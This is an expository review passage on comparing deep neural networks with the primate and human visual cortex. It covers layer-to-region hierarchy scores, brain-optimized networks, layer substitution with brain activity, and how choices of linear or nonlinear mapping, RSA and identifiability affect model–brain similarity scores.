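AlexNet scored 0.42, Inception-v1 0.27 and the 152-layer ResNet 0.14. Predicting one person's voxels from other people's gave 0.59, which Nonaka and colleagues treat as the upper bound. Across 29 networks, the score fell as accuracy on ImageNet rose (r = −0.73). On the same fMRI data, however, more accurate networks predicted individual regions better (the correlation between accuracy and prediction was 0.76 for V4 and 0.68 for HVC). Choosing the most brain-like network by shared variance would therefore tend to favour a modern, accurate one, while choosing by order would tend to favour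 an older, simpler one.

Nonaka and colleagues suggest that architecture explains the low scores. Skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers, may carry V1-like features deep into a ResNet. Inception networks apply filters of several sizes side by side, so one layer may contain units that match different regions. When the team varied the number of fully connected layers in AlexNet from zero to five, two gave the highest hierarchy score, but higher brain areas tended to be easier to predict with more of these layers.

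The score depends only on which region predicts a unit best, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. It also depends on how researchers divide the cortex. Splitting HVC into three parts barely changed the ranking of the networks, but dividing the whole ventral visual cortex by a gradient in its resting-state connections lowered the average score to 0.04.

### Networks trained to predict V1 to V4

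If brains and trained networks share an order, a model may need that order to predict the brain well. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* by training networks directly on the fMRI responses of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. One network had a single branch that predicted all four areas from V1 to V4. Another had four separate branches, each trained on one area. The read-out for every voxel could draw on layers throughout the network, so either design was free to develop an order. They ran the same analyses on AlexNet, fitting only its read-out to the brain.

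They tested for three kinds of hierarchy. In a compositional hierarchy, later areas need more processing steps. In an entailment hierarchy, a model of V4 must contain what a model of V1 needs, but not the reverse. In an integration hierarchy, later areas combine information from larger parts of the image.

To test compositionality, they measured how much of the prediction depended on the lower half of the layers alone, by subtracting the accuracy of the upper half from that of the full model. To test entailment, they froze the features learned for one brain area, fitted a new read-out for another and measured how much accuracy dropped. They summarised the drops in an index that is 1 for strict entailment and 0 for none. To test integration, they measured how much of the image each voxel's read-out covered.

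| Test | AlexNet | One branch trained on the brain | Four separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of lower layers only | About 60% in V1, falling to 30% in V4 | About 60% in V1, falling to 30% in V4 | About 75% in V1–V3, over 90% in V4 |
| Entailment index | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Wider coverage from V1 to V4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four-branch network had neither a compositional nor a strict entailment hierarchy, yet it predicted brain responses as well as the single-branch network. The two performed about equally well in V1, V2 and V3, and the four-branch network was better for 68 per cent of voxels in V4. It had more parameters, but neither design had a clear advantage when St-Yves and colleagues equalised capacity. The best models explained between 37 and 78 per cent of the explainable variance, depending on the person and area, so a hierarchical model could still explain the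 rest better.

St-Yves and colleagues propose a reason why single-branch networks align with the brain. Receptive fields, the parts of the image that cells respond to, grow from V1 to V4, and those of units in a convolutional network also grow with depth. With filters three pixels wide and no pooling, a unit's receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer and 11 after five. A model of a voxel with a large receptive field must therefore use deep layers, even if the voxel's responses could be computed in fewer steps.

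The visual cortex could still be hierarchical. The four-branch network would still predict V2, V3 and V4 if someone deleted its V1 branch, but St-Yves and colleagues note that removing V1 from a brain would eliminate activity in those areas. Their result undermines inferring a shared sequence of processing from accurate prediction or from an orderly match between layers and brain areas.

### Replacing a layer with brain activity

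Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, tested substitution directly. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. With f_l(x) again as the activations at layer l, write h_l for all the processing after that layer. The network's normal answer to image x is h_l(f_l(x)). If r is the brain's response to the same image, the test has two steps:

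1. Fit a matrix W so that W·r ≈ f_l(x) on the training images.
2. For the other images, feed W·r into the network in place of the layer's activations and read off the answer h_l(W·r).

They used eight-fold cross-validation on each data set. The network received no image in the second step, so any correct answer had to come from the brain data, the fitted matrix and the remaining layers.

Two of the data sets were human fMRI. BOLD5000 supplied 1,916 images, two from each of 958 classes, seen by three people, and Generic Object Decoding supplied 1,200 images from 150 classes. Each response came from a single showing of an image. The researchers measured classification by the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over all pairs of classes. For cats and dogs, the AUC is the chance that the network gives a random cat picture a higher "cat" score than a random dog picture, so guessing gives 0.5.

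Signals from every visual region, even V1, let the network classify above chance, and they worked best when fed into its later layers. Standard classifiers trained directly on the brain data performed at chance, with so few examples of each class. VGG-16 could use the weak signals because it had already learned its categories from about a million photographs.

The third data set contained spikes from V4 and IT in two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of 64 objects. The images did not fit VGG-16's categories, so Sexton and Love compared the network's output when driven by the neural recordings with its output for the image itself. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Both V4 and IT again did best at late layers. When Sexton and Love analysed the same recordings by Brain-Score's method, which predicts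 neurons from the network, they obtained the usual pattern, in which early regions match early layers and late regions match late layers. The best-matching layers therefore depended on whether they measured shared variance or substituted brain activity for a layer's activity.

Sexton and Love attribute this to feedback. Most of the variation in an early area may reflect simple properties of the image, while a smaller part carries category information sent back from higher areas. They tested this on the macaque data in 10-millisecond steps using Granger causality, which measures whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another beyond what the other's own past allows. The earliest prediction ran from V4 to IT for spike counts, but from IT to V4 for the ability to drive the network correctly. This fits the feedback account, though a third area that influenced both at different delays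 could produce a similar result.

Feedback also limits what the human results can show. The fMRI signal builds up over seconds, so a V1 voxel mixes the first wave of activity from the eyes with feedback from higher areas. The macaque recordings can separate the two in time, but the earliest area they cover is V4. The evidence about V1 therefore comes from fMRI alone, and it concerns what V1's activity contains over several seconds rather than what V1 computes first.

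Another objection is that part of the match may come from the fitted matrix, which may approximate late layers more easily than early ones. At the image size Sexton and Love used, VGG-16's first layer has 262,144 units (64 filters at 64 by 64 positions), while its last has one score per class. Activity from a noisy region that only roughly separates animals from vehicles could never reproduce the first layer, but could still shift the class scores in the right direction.

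Sexton and Love reply that anyone who claims a match with an early layer needs data good enough to drive that layer. They added random noise to activations at different depths and found that later layers tended to remove it rather than amplify it. They also replaced the brain data with the images themselves, compressed to 1,200 numbers each. These worked best in the earliest layers, so the method doesn't always favour late ones.

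The control with images shows that the procedure can detect an early match, but the images were noise-free, unlike the fMRI responses. The argument about data quality is a good reason not to match V1 with an early layer on this evidence. It does not establish that V1 matches a late layer, because poor data could also produce a late match. A fairer control would add noise to the images until they were as unreliable as the fMRI responses.

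The way researchers fit W also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), which concerns swaps between two artificial networks, distinguishes fitting the map to the replaced activations from fitting it to the final task. A map trained on the task can learn the classification itself. Sexton and Love mainly fitted W to the activations. When they trained it on the labels instead, they found the same pattern with lower accuracy. However, the activations of late layers are already close to category labels, so the two methods differ less in the layers where the brain data did best.

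Even a successful swap may not single out one layer. In *Model Stitching* (2023), a layer from one network could replace any proportionally earlier layer of another, although the researchers had expected this to work only for layers at similar depths. If brain regions behave similarly, the useful evidence is how performance varies across layers, rather than whether a particular swap works.

Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, regard the substitution test as an advance on correlation because it connects brain activity to the network's behaviour. But they stress that the test depends entirely on how brain activity is translated into the network. They also note that the substitution study conflicts with Bashivan and colleagues (2019), who assumed the usual hierarchical match, read V4 from the corresponding layer, and created images that drove macaque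 V4 neurons as intended. Both studies intervened successfully, but they matched V4 to different parts of a network. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the available methods do not settle which layer corresponds to which region. They suggest building networks around an explicit hypothesis about which layers match which regions, as the designers of CORnet-S did.

### Whether brains and networks change in the same way

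A layer and a region might also correspond for only some properties of an image. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, tested this with the Generic Object Decoding data that Sexton and Love used. He asked whether a change between two images, such as from an object to an animal, has matching effects in the brain and in a network.

He defined the changes using three outside models: one based on captions, one trained on images without labels, and one fitted to human judgements of similarity. In each model, he found a direction that tracked a property such as brightness or animacy (whether the picture shows an animal). He then fitted maps that predict how a step along this direction changes the brain's response and the network's activations. Separately, he fitted a linear translator from brain responses to network activations, using individual images. If the change affects both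 systems in the same way, translating the brain's predicted change should give the network's predicted change.

The score is the average mismatch divided by the average mismatch after shuffling the pairs, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is chance. For example, if the average mismatch is 1.0 and shuffling raises it to 2.5, the score is 0.40. Kamitani averaged this score with the one for translation in the opposite direction, using 2,450 ordered pairs of test images.

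Averaged over five people, three networks, and all regions and layers, animacy scored 0.39, the next-best property 0.52 and real-world size 0.72. Animacy matched best between higher visual cortex and deeper layers, while brightness and spatial frequency (how fine the detail is) tended to match best between early areas and shallower layers. Kamitani settled the analysis using one participant's data and found the same contrast in the other four. V1 could therefore align with shallow layers for brightness and still carry the category information that let it drive Sexton and Love's late layers.

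The result depends heavily on the outside models. Only the model fitted to human similarity judgements represented brightness and spatial frequency well enough to pass Kamitani's check. When he removed the outside models and found each property's direction separately in the brain and the network, the scores rose towards chance.

The choice of network barely affected this score. With the outside model based on similarity judgements and no restriction to one property, AlexNet scored 0.579, ResNet-50 0.576 and a vision transformer 0.590. The networks differed when Kamitani decoded each layer's activations from the brain, image by image. The table shows which region worked best for each of eight layers, from shallow to deep.

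| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | V1 | V1 | V2 | V1 | V2 | HVC | HVC | HVC |
| ResNet-50 | V2 | V2 | V2 | V4 | V4 | HVC | V4 | HVC |
| Vision transformer | V2 | V4 | V4 | HVC | HVC | HVC | V3 | V3 |

Kamitani describes the order as fairly clear for AlexNet and less clean for ResNet-50 and the transformer, in line with Nonaka and colleagues. However, the rank correlation between layer and best region is 0.88 for both AlexNet and ResNet-50 and 0.10 for the transformer, so by this simple measure only the transformer lacks the order. Nonaka and colleagues ranked individual units, so their low scores for ResNets also reflect variation within each layer.

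Part of the transformer's disorder may be noise. At its seventh layer, predictions from the best region identified the correct image in 51 per cent of paired comparisons, where guessing gives 50. Without that layer the correlation rises to 0.39. But when the network was used to predict the brain, the transformer's third layer was best for all five regions, so there was no order at all. We would expect this if the receptive-field explanation is right, because a transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first block, so a voxel with a large receptive field doesn't need a deep layer.

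## Linear mappings from activations to neural data

Most of the layer scores described so far come from fitted weighted sums, one of several classes of mapping. The choice of class determines which differences between networks can affect a score. If the class is broad enough to undo the difference between two networks, both get the same score, even if their units are very different.

The table gives the formula for each class. X again contains the network activations and Y the brain responses. ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and λ is the strength of a penalty on the weights W.

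| Mapping class | What the researcher computes | Differences between networks that it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | The reordering P of the units that minimises ‖Y − XP‖² | Order of the units |
| Soft matching | The shares P_ij that maximise the sum of P_ij · corr(x_i, y_j), where every unit has the same total share and so does every neuron | Order and scale of the units |
| Rotation (Procrustes) | The rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖Y − XQ‖² | Rotations and reflections |
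| Unpenalised regression | The weights W that minimise ‖Y − XW‖² | Every linear change that can be reversed |
| Ridge regression | The weights W that minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖² | Rotations and reflections |
| Partial least squares (PLS) | K pairs of directions u and v, found in turn, that maximise the covariance of Xu and Yv, then a regression of Y on the K projections Xu | Rotations and reflections |
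| Sparse non-negative regression | The weights W ≥ 0 that minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ · (sum of the weights) | Order of the units |
| Nonlinear mapping | The function g in a flexible family, such as small neural networks, that minimises ‖Y − g(X)‖² | Almost any change that keeps the images distinguishable |

Preparing the data in different ways changes some of these entries. Researchers usually centre the units first, so that constant shifts don't matter.

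Three invented networks show how the classes differ. Network A has two units, whose activations for four images are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A neuron's spike count is the sum of these two activations, so it fires 1, 1, 2 and 0 spikes. Network B is A with its second unit multiplied by 10. Network C is A rotated by 45 degrees, so its first and second units are the sum and difference of A's units, each divided by √2. There is no noise, and we assume the pattern holds for all other images. The table shows each mapping's score for the neuron.

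| Mapping | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single unit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Soft matching | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Unpenalised regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| PLS, one component | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

### Matching individual units

The strictest one-to-one matching pairs every unit with exactly one neuron, which requires equal numbers of both. Kazemian's lecture uses the same name for a looser rule, which matches each neuron to its most correlated unit and allows one unit to match several neurons. The first row of the table uses this looser rule. Network C scores 1.00 because the rotation happens to produce a unit that matches the neuron exactly.

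The looser rule favours large layers. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe two small networks whose units are uncorrelated with each other's, and a third network that contains copies of the units of both. Under the looser rule, both small networks match the large one perfectly, although they have nothing in common with each other. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with the large network. It treats matching as a transport problem in which every unit holds an equal share of some material and every neuron needs an equal share, and it finds the plan that sends as much as possible between correlated partners. When there are as many units as neurons, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

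Every unit's share must be assigned to some neuron, so units without a counterpart lower the score. C scores only 0.50 in the table because its second unit is uncorrelated with the neuron but still has to be matched with it. Kazemian counts this as the method's main drawback. If a layer has 4,096 units and an experimenter records 100 neurons, each neuron receives the shares of about 41 units, even though the true counterparts of many of those units may be among the unrecorded neurons.

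Matching units also makes sense only where individual neurons have counterparts. Kazemian recommends one-to-one matching for regions such as the retina, whose parts are consistent across individuals, but not for IT, where different animals do not have exactly the same units. Matching units to voxels is even harder to justify, because each voxel mixes the signals of many neurons.

### Rotating the whole layer

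Procrustes analysis does not require individual units to correspond. The researcher may rotate or reflect the whole cloud of activation vectors but may not stretch it. The usual version first centres both tables and scales them to the same overall size, so the distance ranges from 0 to 1.41. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) also describes a version that keeps the overall size, so that a layer with larger responses throughout counts as different.

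Suppose a brain region has two neurons that respond exactly like A's two units. The distance from the region is 0 for A and also for C, because rotating C back by 45 degrees recovers A. For B it is 0.67, because no rotation can undo the stretching of one unit. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that a distance of this kind, the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised systems, limits how much the systems can differ, on average, in the information that linear decoders can extract.

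Whether a comparison should ignore rotations depends on whether a network's individual units matter. One argument is that they do not, because the next layer's weight matrix could absorb any rotation of the activations. Khosla and Williams reply that networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes the axes defined by those units special. In AlexNet's first layer, many filters detect edges, but hardly any do after a random rotation of the filters.

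Khosla and Williams tested whether the axes of deeper layers are arbitrary by training networks from different random starting weights and gradually rotating the activations of one of them. The soft matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, whereas it would have stayed the same on average if the axes were arbitrary. The score also fell when the two networks had different architectures or were trained on different image collections. Training therefore reproduces some of the axis alignment that rotation-invariant measures ignore, but these comparisons were between networks and do not show that units line up with neurons.

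### Weighted sums, with and without a penalty

Stretching the activations also doesn't change the score of an unpenalised regression. The best weights are 1 and 1 for A and 1 and 0.1 for B, and with these weights both networks predict the neuron perfectly. In general, multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix leaves the score unchanged, because the regression weights can include the inverse.

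Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, connect this class to rotations with a single number α between 0 and 1. They transform the centred activations X into

X · (αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

and then look for the best rotation. Here I is the matrix that leaves X unchanged, and the other term rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. At α = 1 the comparison ignores only rotations, reflections and shifts, so A and B differ. At α = 0 it ignores every reversible linear change, and A and B are identical.

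Regression results also depend on the direction of prediction. A's units predict the neuron perfectly, but the neuron predicts each of A's units with a correlation of only 0.71. Williams and colleagues prefer symmetric distances that obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two networks close to a third are also close to each other. This makes it possible to cluster thousands of networks. Kazemian doubts that comparisons with brains should be symmetric, because researchers can read every unit of the network but often only a small sample of neurons. A unit that the recorded neurons fail to predict may have a counterpart elsewhere in the region. But the claim that a layer and a region represent the same things, and not only that the layer contains what the region represents, requires evidence in both directions.

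When there are many units and few images, researchers need a penalty to avoid overfitting, and the penalty makes the scale of the units matter. In this example, the neuron's response is the sum of A's two units, and B differs only in that its second unit's activations are ten times as large. After centring, A's units are uncorrelated and each has a sum of squares of 1, so ridge regression with penalty λ gives both a weight of 1 / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, both weights are 0.5, and the prediction is half the right size but perfectly correlated with the neuron. In B, the second unit's sum of squares is 100 and its weight is 10 / (100 + λ), or about 0.099. That unit now contributes 0.99 of the correct amount while the first still contributes 0.5, so the prediction's correlation with the neuron falls to 0.95.

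The choice of score can reverse the ranking. If the score is the share of variance explained, which also penalises predictions of the wrong size, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.87. With λ = 10, A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.58, although A's correlation is still perfect. Standardising every unit turns B back into A and removes the difference. But it also makes the result depend on the axes, so rotating the activations can now change the ridge regression score.

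In practice, researchers pick λ by cross-validation. With noise-free data, this would give a penalty near zero, and A and B would tie. Noisy recordings need a larger penalty, which puts a layer at a disadvantage if its useful units have small activations.

PLS limits the mapping by restricting the number of components. For a single neuron, the first component weights each unit by its covariance with the neuron. For A the weights are 1 and 1, which is already correct. For B they are 1 and 10, so the second unit almost completely determines the prediction, and the score falls to 0.71. A second component would restore it to 1.00. PLS therefore behaves like unpenalised regression when it has many components, but with few it depends on which directions in the layer vary most.

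Sparse non-negative regression allows no negative weights, and its penalty on the sum of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero. It is therefore sensitive to changes that affect no other linear class in the table except the matching methods. If someone flips the sign of A's second unit, ordinary regression gives that unit a weight of −1. Non-negative regression cannot, so it relies on the first unit alone and scores 0.71. A researcher can also compare sparse and ridge weights by silencing units in the network.

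### Comparing distances instead of fitting weights

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed RSA, which avoids matching units with neurons or voxels by comparing only the distances between stimuli in each system. The lists of straight-line distances for the example are as follows.

| Pair of images | Networks A and C | Network B | The neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
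| 1 and 2 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 2 |

C has the same straight-line distances as A because rotation does not change them. Rotation can change correlation distances, which subtract each image's average over the units. The lists of distances for A and B correlate at only 0.50. Many researchers use a rank correlation instead, because they expect the order of the distances to be more trustworthy than their size. With ranks, the correlation between A and B rises to 0.87.

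For the region whose two neurons copy A's units, A therefore scores 1.00 and B scores 0.50 or 0.87, although a weighted sum of either network's units would predict each neuron perfectly. For the single neuron, RSA gives a correlation of zero with all three networks. The neuron responds equally to images 1 and 2, which A places as far apart as any pair. RSA tests whether two systems arrange the images in the same way, so it penalizes a network for any distinction that the recorded neurons do not make. According to Kazemian, RSA's main weakness is that systems that differ only by a linear transformation can look very different.

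Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) explain in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* that if the noise is equally strong in every channel and independent of the stimulus, the distances between response patterns determine how well any property of the stimuli can be decoded. The distances do not show where the neurons are, which neuron responds to what, or whether a few neurons or many carry a given piece of information. Whether this is an advantage depends on the question. The identity of individual neurons may be irrelevant to someone who wants to know what a region makes available to the rest of the brain.

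Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) explain in *Representational models* why RSA and ridge regression both separate A from B. A ridge penalty amounts to assuming, before seeing the data, that the weights are random numbers centred on zero with the same spread for every unit. Under this assumption, the average squared difference between a neuron's responses to two images is proportional to the squared distance between the images in the network. For images 1 and 4 that squared distance is 1 in both networks, but for images 2 and 4 it is 1 in A and 100 in B. Ridge regression on B therefore starts from the expectation that most neurons follow the second unit. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte conclude that the penalty is an essential part of the hypothesis under test, not just a technical aid to fitting.

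A unit's scale probably should not count as part of a hypothesis about the brain. Many networks apply a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. In these networks, multiplying the second unit's incoming weights and constant term by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 would turn A into B without changing any later computation. Rescaling weights in this way cannot produce a rotation, because the rule acts on each unit separately. For these networks, RSA and ridge regression thus penalise differences in scale, which don't affect the computation, and ignore rotations, which may matter. If the units are noisy, as neurons are, scale does matter, because a larger signal is easier to read.

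Researchers can make RSA less sensitive to scale by fitting some weights. Kaniuth and Hebart (2021), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, point out that the classical method treats every unit as equally important. They compute the similarity between images m and n as

s_mn = (β_1·x_m1·x_n1 + β_2·x_m2·x_n2 + … + β_p·x_mp·x_np) / p

where x_mi is the activation of unit i for image m, after standardising each image's pattern across the p units. Classical RSA with correlations sets every β to 1. The reweighted version fits the β values by ridge regression, so that the similarities match those from the brain or from behaviour, and tests them on images that played no part in the fit. Leaving out the standardising step, a β of 0.01 for B's second unit would recover A's similarities exactly. The method therefore ignores the scale of single units, but not rotations, since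 each β belongs to one unit.

Kaniuth and Hebart compared seven layers from each of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with four sets of human similarity judgements and four sets of fMRI data. Reweighting the network features significantly improved the match in 119 of the 168 comparisons and significantly worsened it in 8. In some cases it also changed which network matched best. They also simulated a comparison between a better model, which contained all the relevant features plus irrelevant ones, and a worse model, which contained only some of the relevant features. Classical RSA scored the worse model higher, while reweighted RSA scored the better model higher.

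The gain involves more fitting than the formula suggests. The largest layers had 802,816 units, each with its own weight, while 118 images provide only 6,903 pairs. Reweighted RSA is still much more constrained than an encoding model, which would need separate weights for each voxel, or about 200 million for the 250 voxels that Kaniuth and Hebart used per region. But it can exceed the usual noise ceiling, because reweighting can bring the model closer to each participant than the group average is. Kaniuth and Hebart therefore recommend reweighting the participants' data too when estimating the ceiling.

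Differences of this kind have made RSA results hard to reconcile. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues) notes that RSA has led to contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons between primate vision and deep networks.

### Choosing the mapping by the goal

No class of mapping is right for every purpose, so Ivanova and colleagues argue that the research goal should determine the choice. They distinguish several goals that researchers often lump together.

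Some research goals give no theoretical reason to require a linear mapping. Researchers who only want to know whether a region carries information about a feature can use any mapping that predicts held-out data better than chance. For example, finding that V1 contains information about an imagined scene would be valuable even if it took an unconstrained nonlinear decoder to reveal it. Researchers who want to simulate experiments on a computer need predictions close to the noise ceiling, and the features could even be raw pixels.

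When researchers compare feature sets, a powerful mapping can perform transformations that the network would otherwise have to perform. If they want to know whether IT resembles an early or a late layer, a flexible mapping may turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and remove the difference they wanted to measure.

We can check the warning with network A. Suppose another neuron fires when exactly one of A's units is active, so its responses to the four images are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Neither unit correlates with this neuron, and no weighted sum of the two does either. Now suppose A's next layer keeps the two units a_1 and a_2 and adds a third, h, equal to the larger of a_1 + a_2 − 1 and zero. The activations of h are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and a_1 + a_2 − 2h gives the neuron's responses exactly. With linear mappings, the early layer scores 0 and the later one scores 1.00. But if the mapping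 is itself a small neural network with two hidden units, the first hidden unit can compute a_1 + a_2 from the early layer and the second can compute h, so both layers score 1.00.

A weighted sum cannot add a nonlinear step, but it may still be too flexible for some comparisons. In an fMRI comparison by Khosla and Williams, ridge regression ranked networks and visual streams similarly, while soft matching separated them.

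When features have names, such as "faces" or "vertical lines", a researcher may want to interpret each weight as the contribution of its feature. This requires a linear mapping, preferably a sparse one. The interpretation becomes unreliable when features are correlated or a ridge penalty has spread the weight among them. The units of a deep network rarely have names, so researchers usually interpret the layer as a whole and use linearity only to limit how much the mapping can change the layer's activations.

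Ivanova and colleagues also point out that blood oxygen responds to neural activity nonlinearly and with a delay. If the mapping leaves this out, a feature set that happens to resemble the blood response may score higher than one that describes the neurons better. For blood-oxygen data, a mapping with a specific nonlinear step for this response is more realistic than a general linear one.

One proposal is to replace the division into linear and nonlinear mappings with a measure of complexity. If two feature sets predict equally well, the one that needs the simpler mapping would count as the better fit. In the example, that would be the later layer, because it does not need the hidden units. However, complexity is hard to measure. Counting parameters assigns the same complexity to a mapping with 500 nonzero weights as to one with three, if both could have used the same units. Measuring the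 length of a mapping's shortest description requires first deciding which mappings are probable. Counting the training examples needed to reach a given accuracy is practical, but it may not capture what a mapping could express with more data.

### Why linear became the default

Researchers use linear mappings partly for practical reasons. Standard statistical software can fit them quickly and from little data, while flexible mappings need large data sets that neuroscientists have only recently had. Sensory neuroscientists also had a tradition of applying a fixed nonlinear transformation to the stimulus and fitting a linear mapping to the result. A deep network can easily serve as a more elaborate fixed transformation in the same scheme.

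The theoretical argument for linear mappings is based on what neurons can compute. Kazemian's lecture explains the choice by citing Hung and colleagues (2005), who read object identity from populations of neurons in IT. If each stage of the brain takes a weighted sum of the stage before it, two populations that differ only by a linear transformation give the next stage the same information. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note that a single neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum, so a linear decoder shows what a neuron might extract from a population in one step.

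A linear read-out is useful because it can distinguish stages of visual processing that a more powerful decoder would not. The retina contains all the visual information about whether a picture shows a cat, but a weighted sum can extract the category only after several nonlinear steps. A sufficiently powerful decoder would find the category in both the retina and IT, and so miss this difference.

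The argument applies to decoding, however, which maps a population of neurons to a hypothetical reader. Most comparisons with networks map artificial units to recorded neurons instead. Those units are not inputs to the recorded neuron, so it is not literally their reader, and the mapping may only reflect how an electrode or voxel samples the region.

Even for decoding, unconstrained linear weights can use information that no real neuron could. If the activations of A's second unit were 100 times smaller, regression would still predict the neuron perfectly by giving that unit a weight of 100. But if each activation reached a downstream neuron with random noise of 0.1, this weight would amplify the noise to 10, while the signal ranges only from 0 to 2.

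Ivanova and colleagues give an example from fMRI. A linear classifier can decode the orientation of stripes from V1, partly because orientation preferences vary across V1's map of the visual field. This large-scale pattern is distinct from the activity of the fine columns of neurons that compute orientation. A classifier can use the pattern, but that does not mean other neurons do. Some decoders also combine signals from the whole brain, and no single region receives all of these signals.

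Weighted sums can also be too restrictive. Ivanova and colleagues cite evidence that real neurons read their inputs sparsely and nonlinearly. If a neuron fires when exactly one of A's units is active, its response takes only one additional nonlinear step to compute from A, yet a linear mapping from A could not predict it at all. Linear mappings can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a downstream neuron can read. Limiting the number of inputs would be more realistic, but researchers cannot do this with voxels, because each voxel already combines a great many neurons. Others propose choosing the class of mappings by testing which ones predict one animal's responses from another's.

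A linear decoder can also recover information that the brain does not use. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish a response's sensitivity to a feature from its functionality, meaning whether the rest of the brain uses it. They define sensitivity as the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. If ripe and unripe apples are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and a response that removes 0.6 bits has a sensitivity of 0.6. Activity might spill over into an area that plays no part in judging ripeness, and a linear decoder could still recover ripeness from that area. To find out whether the brain uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activity and observe the effect on behaviour.

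## What a flexible mapping hides

Networks A, B and C in the earlier example have different units, but unpenalised regression gives all three a perfect score because the weights absorb the differences. If the neuron belonged to a brain that worked like A, we could not tell from the score. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data and analysis together are enough to pick out the right model among the candidates. Testing on new images does not solve it, because a mapping can accurately predict responses to new images even when much of its accuracy comes from the fitting.

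### Networks that tie

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, separated the effect of training from the effect of fitting. They compared nine ImageNet-trained networks, 8 to 201 layers deep, with the fMRI responses of 24 people to 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. They also made an untrained copy of each network by drawing random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones.

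To fit a layer, they reduced it to 100 principal components and computed the distances between pictures along each component. They then fitted the non-negative weights that best combined these distances into the ones measured in human IT, and tested the result on other people and other pictures. The table shows the share of explainable variance that the networks captured on average. All four figures also include fitted weights across layers.

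| Network | Components not reweighted | Components reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Training or reweighting alone helped modestly, but combining them helped far more. Storrs and colleagues conclude that object recognition teaches networks useful features, but in different proportions from those in inferior temporal cortex (IT).

Reweighting also removed the differences between networks. Before it, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the variation between people would explain. Afterwards no pair did, and neither a network's depth nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its score. These ties are weak evidence that the networks are equally good, because each test used only 12 distinct pictures. But reweighting revealed a difference between brain areas. Without it, trained networks matched V1 and IT best at about the same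 depth (59 and 56 per cent of the way through). With it, the best match came at 48 per cent for V1 and 70 per cent for IT.

Larger comparisons have also produced ties. According to Höfling and colleagues, Conwell and colleagues (2024) showed that very different architectures can match the brain about equally well, and that the variety of training images had the most consistent influence on the score. In their own comparison of 47 networks, Höfling and colleagues counted a network as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95 per cent interval, and found several such networks for most brain regions. This rule is lenient, because an interval based on ten people can be wide and a paired comparison within each person would separate networks more sharply. But when the mapping was a weighted sum, the best networks also predicted most regions at least as well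 as other people's brains did, so there was little room for any network to stand out on that measure.

The networks may also tie because they really are alike. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different designs, tasks and training images learn a shared set of dimensions. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of the most widely shared ones hardly changed its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that, in macaque IT, more widely shared dimensions correlated with better prediction of neural responses among trained networks (r = 0.74) but not among untrained ones (r = 0.06).

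If all good networks share the features that matter for the brain, no change to the mapping will separate them by those features. With real brains, researchers cannot easily tell whether networks are hard to separate for this reason or because the mapping is too flexible, since they don't know which network is right.

### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, avoided this difficulty by replacing the brain with a target network. They recorded 3,000 units from one of its layers and tested which of six candidate networks predicted them best. The candidates were three convolutional networks, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which alternately mixes information across image patches and across features. One candidate always had the target's architecture, usually with different starting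 weights. The target's responses contained no noise, so conditions were much better than in any experiment on a brain.

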